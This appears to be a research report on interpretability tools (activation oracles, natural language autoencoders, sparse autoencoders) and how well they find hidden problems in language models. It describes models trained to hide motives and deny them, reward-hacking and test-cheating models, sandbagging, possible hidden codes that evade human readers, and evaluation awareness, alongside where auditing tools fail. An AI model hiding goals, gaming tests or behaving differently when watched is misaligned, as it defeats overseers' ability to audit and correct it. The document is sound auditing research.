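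How much harm this does depends on the test. Detection and simulation compare predictions with real activations, so a plausible but wrong label will usually score badly. But both models can interpret a label in the same way when a person wouldn't. If the explainer writes "legal language" for a feature that responds to numbered lists, a scorer that makes the same association might look for numbered lists, and the label would score well but mislead a person. The risk is greater when the grader only rates how convincing an explanation sounds. It is also greater when the model that wrote the label also writes all the test cases, because it may miss the same exceptions in both.

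*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a better design, in which Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small each write feature labels and test the other's. The test includes random passages and harder ones where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. The harder passages can expose vague labels that would pass a test using only random ones.

Models from different companies are not necessarily independent, since they learn from much of the same text. In the study of circuits, Claude wrote the explanations and GPT-5 graded them, and both had learned about the Mary and John circuit in training. A capable model could also deliberately mislead people when it explains or grades another model, so developers need some checks that do not rely on any model's explanations or grades.

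Human review is slow but practical for a sample. At five minutes per label, checking 400 random labels would take about 33 hours and would give the error rate of the whole set to within about five percentage points. That is enough to decide whether the labels are good enough for browsing or a first search, but not to establish that a particular feature labelled "deception" tracks deception. Anyone relying on that feature has to test it individually, with texts chosen to prove the label wrong and with interventions on the model.

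## How truthful are AI systems that translate a model's activations into text?

Activation verbalizers describe an activation directly in words, without first labelling features. Their descriptions usually get the general subject right, but many of their specific claims, and in some tests most, have no support in the text the target model was reading. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they usually have nothing to check claims about the model's thinking against, and those claims are the main reason for building the tools.

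### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the target model. An oracle's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's run, the software adds an activation *v* from the target to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

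*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The bars stand for length, so the formula keeps the direction of *v* but rescales it to the length of *h*. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 250, the software divides *v* by 25 before adding it.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about an assistant's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the tokens just before or after the activation. Training took 10 chip-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion, or about $40 and $360 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier.

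Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word without saying it. None of the oracle's training examples involved a model with a secret. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It received only activations, so it must have found the word in them.

A question put to an oracle can suggest the answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian may answer yes just because that sounds likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked about an assistant's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

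### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without a question. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 and has used it to audit models before release. An NLA consists of two models, both made from the target:

- The activation verbalizer reads an activation in place of one token's usual list of numbers and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
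- The activation reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation, which should match the original.

A verbalizer that is just a copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude receives the text but not the activation, so its answers are informed guesses. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

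The next stage needs no guesses from Claude. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into numbers. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, then favours the descriptions that gave the smallest errors. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. Both models are trying to reduce this loss:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

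Here *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

*h̄* is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

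The loss does not require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the FVE kept rising. A penalty for moving too far from the style of the warm start helps keep the descriptions in ordinary English.

### The cost of a description

Training an NLA requires reinforcement learning on two language models about as large as the target model. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $2,300. Training separate NLAs for all 62 layers would cost about $140,000, plus the cost of the warm starts.

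Using an NLA is expensive too. At 300 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating:

10,000 × 300 = 3 million tokens

The verbalizer is as large as the target, so this takes roughly 300 times as much computation as running the target on the transcript once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a figure closer to 500 tokens per description and consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

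Investigators can instead describe the activations at only a sample of the transcript's tokens. Fifty descriptions of 300 tokens each take only 15,000 tokens to generate, but the sample can easily miss a brief passage. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of the transcript, 50 random tokens miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Even a description of the right token may not help if the information is in a different layer from the one described.

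### What Anthropic's tests found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on facts they could check, such as a user's occupation or the topic of a text. A grader tried to recover each fact from the NLA's description alone. The grader's success rate rose as the NLAs were trained for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA rose from 83% to 86%. These results show that the descriptions carry information, but they don't show that an NLA is needed to get it, because a language model that read the original text would probably have done very well on all these tests.

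The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For Claude Opus 4.6, a judge accepted about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about other details. Most of the false claims were related to the subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real set of royal annals that the passage did not mention.

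Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for ways to identify true claims. They compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims appearing in several descriptions were more likely to be true. Such repetition is useful evidence, but weaker than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all. Deleting true claims also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

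The two models could also develop a hidden code, in which the reconstructor uses something in the text that people can't see. The researchers reordered the text's paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so little of the information depends on exact wording or order. But these changes would not expose a code made of false facts. If the verbalizer always named the wrong king when an activation had a certain property, the French translation would repeat the error.

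### Descriptions that are useful and mostly unsupported

Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how useful these NLAs' descriptions were and how many of their claims the original text supported. To measure usefulness, they had a language model read only the description and either answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, or pick the real continuation from ten options. To measure support, they had a model that could see the original text split the description into claims and check each one.

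| NLA for | Questions about the text answered correctly | Real continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

A description can be useful even when its details are wrong. One text explained that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the model's activation for this text gave three names as the real one, all false, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could still tell from the description that the text reveals somebody's real name, and might even guess that the surname ends in "-ell".

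The last column probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it measures whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim is accurate about the model. A verbalizer's correct report that the model planned to end a line with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared. This does not explain invented names and quotations.

Better reconstruction did not make the claims more truthful in either study. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had earlier found that the share stayed flat for its Claude models. The two studies used different models, data and judges, so it is hard to say why their results disagree.

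### Why the reward allows false claims

The reward compares one list of numbers with another, so a false claim gets the same reward as a true one if it helps the reconstructor equally. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. If a verbalizer swaps the words "trademark" and "copyright" in everything it writes, and its reconstructor swaps them back before reading, every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a person who reads the descriptions will be misled. Therefore, no FVE, however high, can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean.

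The proof shows only that such an NLA could exist. An experiment that Denamganaï cites comes closer to showing what training does in practice. Researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B, one with a normal warm start and one for which they had asked Claude to write false statements about each text:

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
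| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA produced 99.3% implausible statements, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, normal one. The normal NLA's share of plausible statements also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

Reinforcement learning did remove useless text in another run, where the researchers had added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary in the warm start. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to distinguish activations. Claude's false statements, by contrast, still varied with the text and often quoted its last word correctly, which may be much of what the reconstructor needs.

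The experiment used a small model and little training data, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced many more true statements. But that NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61, so an NLA with a higher FVE isn't necessarily more truthful.

### A reward for narrowing down the possibilities

Lek and colleagues identify another flaw in the reward: a true and informative description may not increase it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the real one is (1, 0). The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four. But the reconstructor must give a single answer of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The average error is also 2 with no description at all, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for writing "horizontal".

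Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

noisy copy = *a* × activation + *b* × random noise, with *a*² + *b*² = 1

The reconstructor must identify which part of the noisy copy is noise, and the more the verbalizer's description helps, the higher the verbalizer's reward. Suppose the noisy copy points halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without a description, the two are equally likely to be the original. The word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so the verbalizer gets a reward for using it. The software repeats this for noise levels from nearly none to nearly total and adds up the results.

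Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported or contradicted claims on all three models:

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

Accuracy on questions about the text stayed within one percentage point of the standard method's. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for two models and better for the third.

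This is a real improvement, but about three in five claims from even the best of these NLAs are unsupported. The new reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so a consistently wrong name that helps separate signal from noise would get the same reward as the right one. Lek and colleagues considered training on the original text as well, but that would encourage the verbalizer to describe what the text contains rather than what someone can learn from the activation.

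### Claims about what the model was thinking

Anthropic acknowledges that invented details are easy to catch by checking the transcript, but that similar errors in claims about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. Its researchers read NLA descriptions for themes and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

One such method is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For the couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 planned to write "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

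A second experiment addresses the possibility that this edit worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. Claude had to give an odd number but learned from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description had captured Claude's belief about the situation.

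Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue for a weaker conclusion. The edit may work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers lose points. Its effect shows that something in the activation influences the choice, but that could be a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards one answer. They make the same objection to the evidence that NLAs detect evaluation awareness.

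Their objection seems right, and the experiments are also better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. A researcher could write both versions of the text by hand and still get a difference that changes the answer. This would show that the reconstructor can turn English into suitable numbers, but not whether the verbalizer's original description was accurate.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. A passport number identifies a traveller without describing them. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, but a human reader wants to know what the activation does.

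### Can a reader pick out the true account?

Denamganaï tested this distinction on 96 conversations for Qwen2.5 7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of what had happened and up to eight false versions that changed one or two details, such as replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-traveling". Another language model then read the NLA's description and tried to pick the true account.

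Because the rivals are all edits of the same account, a reader can sometimes spot the original without any evidence. Denamganaï corrected for this by repeating the test with a description from the wrong conversation:

gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

If the two scores are 0.70 and 0.60, the gain is 25%. A gain of 0% means the right description did not help, and 100% means the reader always ranked the true account first.

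The descriptions were quite good for helping a reader tell which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. When the reader had to separate the true account from close rivals, the gain was only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same reader gained 92% to 100% when given the transcript itself.

The verbalizer may not be the only reason details are missing from the descriptions. Each description covered one activation near the end of a conversation, and that activation may not contain every detail of what came before. Methods that read the activation directly gained no more than about 30%, so some of the missing details may have been absent from it or hard to extract.

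A second test avoids this problem and concerns the model's own processing. Denamganaï ran the model on multiple-choice questions with and without hints in the prompts to learn when a hint had caused its answer. A probe could detect this from the activation, so the activation contained the information. But the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little from them about whether it had affected the answer. An investigator who concluded from this omission that the hint had no effect would often have been wrong.

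An activation oracle for Gemma did no better than the NLA on these tests, but Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text." A specific question about hints might have worked better, but it would also have suggested an answer. Both target models are small by current standards, so the results may differ for a model like Claude.

### Does an oracle know when it is right?

An interpreter that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence is reliable. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on four oracles with 20 secret words. They collected 6,000 answers for each oracle and each way of measuring confidence.

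The simplest way to measure an oracle's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100, but these numbers did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6 27B gave slightly higher numbers when it was wrong.

Asking the same question 20 times worked much better. The oracle's answers vary somewhat at random, and the share that agree is used as the confidence. If 15 out of 20 answers are "blue", the confidence is 75%. In one real case, the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, but the share that agreed was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

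The last two columns below give the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

| Oracle for | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
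| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Answers with higher agreement are generally more likely to be right, but 75% agreement does not always mean a 75% chance of being right. Agreement differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 6 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and about 18 for Gemma 2 9B. Torrielli and colleagues found that adjusting the amount of randomness reduced this gap, and that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose the setting.

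The table also shows that oracles have more information than their free-text answers contain. They often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which took up probability that could have gone to the right answer. When the software instead scored each of the 20 candidates, accuracy rose for every oracle, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones even better than agreement did.

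But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of 20 candidates, and usually no examples with known answers. Agreement still helps such an auditor decide what to check first, though it can't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

### An oracle that learned not to report a word

It would be natural to expect that an oracle trained on a suspicious model's activations would become an expert on that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the reverse. They trained versions of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of different versions. In the clearest case, the oracles named the hidden word this often:

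| The oracle trained on activations from | Hidden word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Each oracle's failure was mostly limited to one word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability but could still report "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret. Every oracle also read those models less well.

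A probe could still detect the word inside the oracles, but their later layers ranked it lower among the possible answers. Undoing the oracle training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore it. The oracles probably learned to ignore traces of the word because these were in nearly every activation during training and never helped with an answer.

These oracles were often confident in their wrong answers, so asking 20 times would probably give the same wrong word repeatedly. The finding comes from tests on one small model with artificial secrets. Still, a real hidden goal might also leave traces in most of a model's activations, and an auditor who trained an oracle on that model could make the goal harder to find.

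### When the interpreter is a copy of its target

An interpreter is much easier to train if it starts as a copy of the target model, because the copy already represents information in nearly the same way. The oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested share all their weights with their targets, except for a small set added to each oracle. However, an interpreter that starts as a copy may have the same faults as its target.

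In its work on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made both the verbalizer and the reconstructor from that model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the text for the warm start, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims were true. People checked some of the other grading by hand, and the source texts provide an independent check on claims about context. Agreement among several versions of Claude is much weaker evidence for claims about the model's thinking.

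A verbalizer copied from its target model also starts with the target's knowledge. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a model with a deliberately implanted motive, they made the NLA from that same model, as they would in a real audit, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the motive. If its description mentions the motive, the auditor has learned something true about the model. But the description is weaker evidence that the motive was active at that moment, because the verbalizer might have drawn the idea from its own weights rather than from the activations.

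An interpreter made from a deceptive model might also be deceptive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even if its target would not, because the reward favours descriptions that capture as much of the activation as possible. It is plausible that this reward gets the information into the description, but it doesn't depend on which words carry that information. If the verbalizer and reconstructor are both copies of a model that avoids a subject, they could learn to express it in terms a person would not recognise. Denamganaï looked for such private conventions in Qwen and Gemma, neither of which had any known reason to hide anything, by giving descriptions written for one model family's reconstructor to another's. The other family's reconstructor did as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did, but Gemma's descriptions showed some sign of private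 meanings.

A partial solution is to train the interpreter on an earlier version of the model. The best oracle in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe how the activations of a word-hiding model differed from those of the original model. This recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. The approach requires an earlier version free of the problem, and a developer may not know when the problem began.

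Simpler tools such as probes are more independent, because they have no memory of their own and cannot invent an explanation. A probe detected the influence of the hints when the descriptions did not mention them. But a probe detects only the property that a researcher chose. A verbalizer can suggest something nobody had thought to look for, which the investigator then has to test by other means.

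## Do interpretability tools find hidden problems that simpler methods miss?

Interpretability tools sometimes find problems that simpler methods miss, but in most published comparisons a simpler method did at least as well. The tools have done better when investigators did not know what to look for than when they already had a particular concept or cause in mind.

A fair comparison measures uplift, which is how much more often investigators solve the same problem with the tool than without it. Suppose a model refuses a request, and a verbalizer's description of its activations mentions fraud. If the user's message mentions a stolen credit card, the description adds little, because a reader could guess that from the transcript. Besides reading the transcript, simpler alternatives include questioning the model in many different ways, searching its training data and training a simple probe.

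A developer with two weeks left before a release needs to know which method finds the most problems, which means comparing interpretability tools with black-box methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an online essay, objects that such comparisons reward methods for improving a score rather than for producing understanding. That is a reasonable concern when deciding how to fund basic research.

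### A model with a planted motive

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built an auditing game that later studies have reused. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on text that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These included scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Investigators had to find the model's underlying motive, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly.

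*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people took part without knowing the motive, and three found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to the training data was crucial to success in the earlier versions of the game. When researchers later replaced the people with AI agents, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The first SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data.

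Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the game harder by training an SAE and an NLA on ordinary text only. They gave these tools to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no prior knowledge of the published game. Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found a description of the model's activations that contained the phrase "known reward model biases".

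This is the clearest published case of an interpretability tool outperforming other methods, but several details favoured the NLA. It was a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information about the motive. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and in a real audit, auditors would not know in advance which layer to read. When agents could search the text that contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

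A success rate of 12% may still be useful, because agents are easy to rerun. If runs were independent, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one of ten found the motive, compared with at most 26% for agents that succeed in under 3% of runs. The auditor would then have to work out which of the ten reports to believe, when most of them would be wrong.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

A test with one planted motive cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained half of the models on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour, using a milder method for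 half of each group and a stronger one for the other half.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The best tools made the model produce text in unusual ways:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
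| The model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer whose first words are fixed, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated behaviour-testing tool | 30.9% |
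| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools in the study were SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs, and the logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into likely next words. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. For models with the stronger training, agents with white-box tools had success rates 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower than agents with chat alone.

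Results were more encouraging in some individual cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and an agent that could only chat with it found this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about specific policies, and it succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with two of the black-box methods. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this, but when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

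Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could fail to solve a case even when a tool produced the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead.

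The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025. A stronger one might make better use of noisy tools, but it would probably also ask better questions, so the black-box methods might improve just as much. The choice of models to test matters more. Having a model continue raw text works particularly well if it learned its secret from documents, because it may reproduce them. A harmful goal that emerged gradually in training might leave no such text behind. On the hardest group of models, which had learned their secrets from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

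In an auditing game from a separate 2025 study, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box methods were also not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Most real investigations start when a model behaves oddly for reasons nobody planned. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system built to collect such cases and find their causes by experiment. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and Claude flags surprising behaviour. An agent then tries different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

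In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the misleading names were the cause.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Some predictors could also use an interpretability tool up to five times. The scores below come from 1,294 of these questions about Gemma. Each score is the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability to an edit that had a substantial effect than to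 one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a smaller target model. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings but found none that helped.

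The tools did influence the answers. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel the user had not mentioned, "xqc", after copying the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another, Gemma explained a fragment of code incorrectly, and the descriptions helped the predictor identify that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation regardless of the surrounding code.

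The main problem was that the descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions that the predictor consulted stated the causal link in only three cases. Adding the hints they did contain to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games because a planted secret often shows up in the activations but nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out. When the cause is a phrase in the prompt, a careful reader has already seen it. The experiment also excluded tools that intervene on the model and did not test tools that trace circuits, which might be better at showing how a cause and its effect connect.

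For this kind of question, an investigator who can run the model can do even better by editing the prompt and seeing how the model's behavior changes. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. Interpretability tools are needed most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. The tools' failure on questions with checkable answers is a reason to trust them less on these questions, but it doesn't prove that they fail there.

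### When the investigator knows what to look for

A probe is the natural simpler method for detecting a known property. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of request. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activation, so it might learn an accidental pattern in the training examples, whereas a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to.

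The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The test used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were not in the training set.

| Classifier | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
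|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit them | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted them | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

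Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that adding SAE-based probes to a set of simpler ones did not consistently improve results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods also beat SAEs at steering. In 2024, Anthropic found that classifiers using SAE features could compete with ordinary probes at recognising harmful prompts about bioweapons, but still considered ordinary probes a strong alternative that was simpler to use.

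SAEs are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. In the harmful-request project, SAEs revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. A classifier could have learned that difference instead of recognising harm, so the team removed it. Smith and colleagues think they might have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda writes that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

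### What audits before release have found

In several published cases from Anthropic's audits of its own models, ordinary observation revealed the problem and the NLA helped to explain it.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One replied in Russian to a distressed user whose message mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and they seldom mentioned any other foreign language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original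 language. They found such examples in the training data, which strongly confirmed their suspicion.

In another test, Claude had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer itself before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the question and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

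A capable model might have suggested both explanations without any access to activations. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviours to two older Claude models, whose training data predated the NLA research, and asked for the five likeliest causes. Each model answered ten times:

| Behaviour | Published cause among Opus 4.1's first three guesses | Among Opus 4.5's first three guesses |
|---|---|---|
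| Answering in the wrong language | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The people who wrote these descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made it easier for the models to guess. Still, an investigator could probably have reached the same conclusion about the Russian reply by starting with the models' three guesses and searching the training data. The NLA helped by making one guess look more promising than the others.

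Evaluation awareness is a better example of something transcripts can miss. Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding and found signs of evaluation awareness in the NLA descriptions for 16% of the tests, although Claude never mentioned a test in its answers. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

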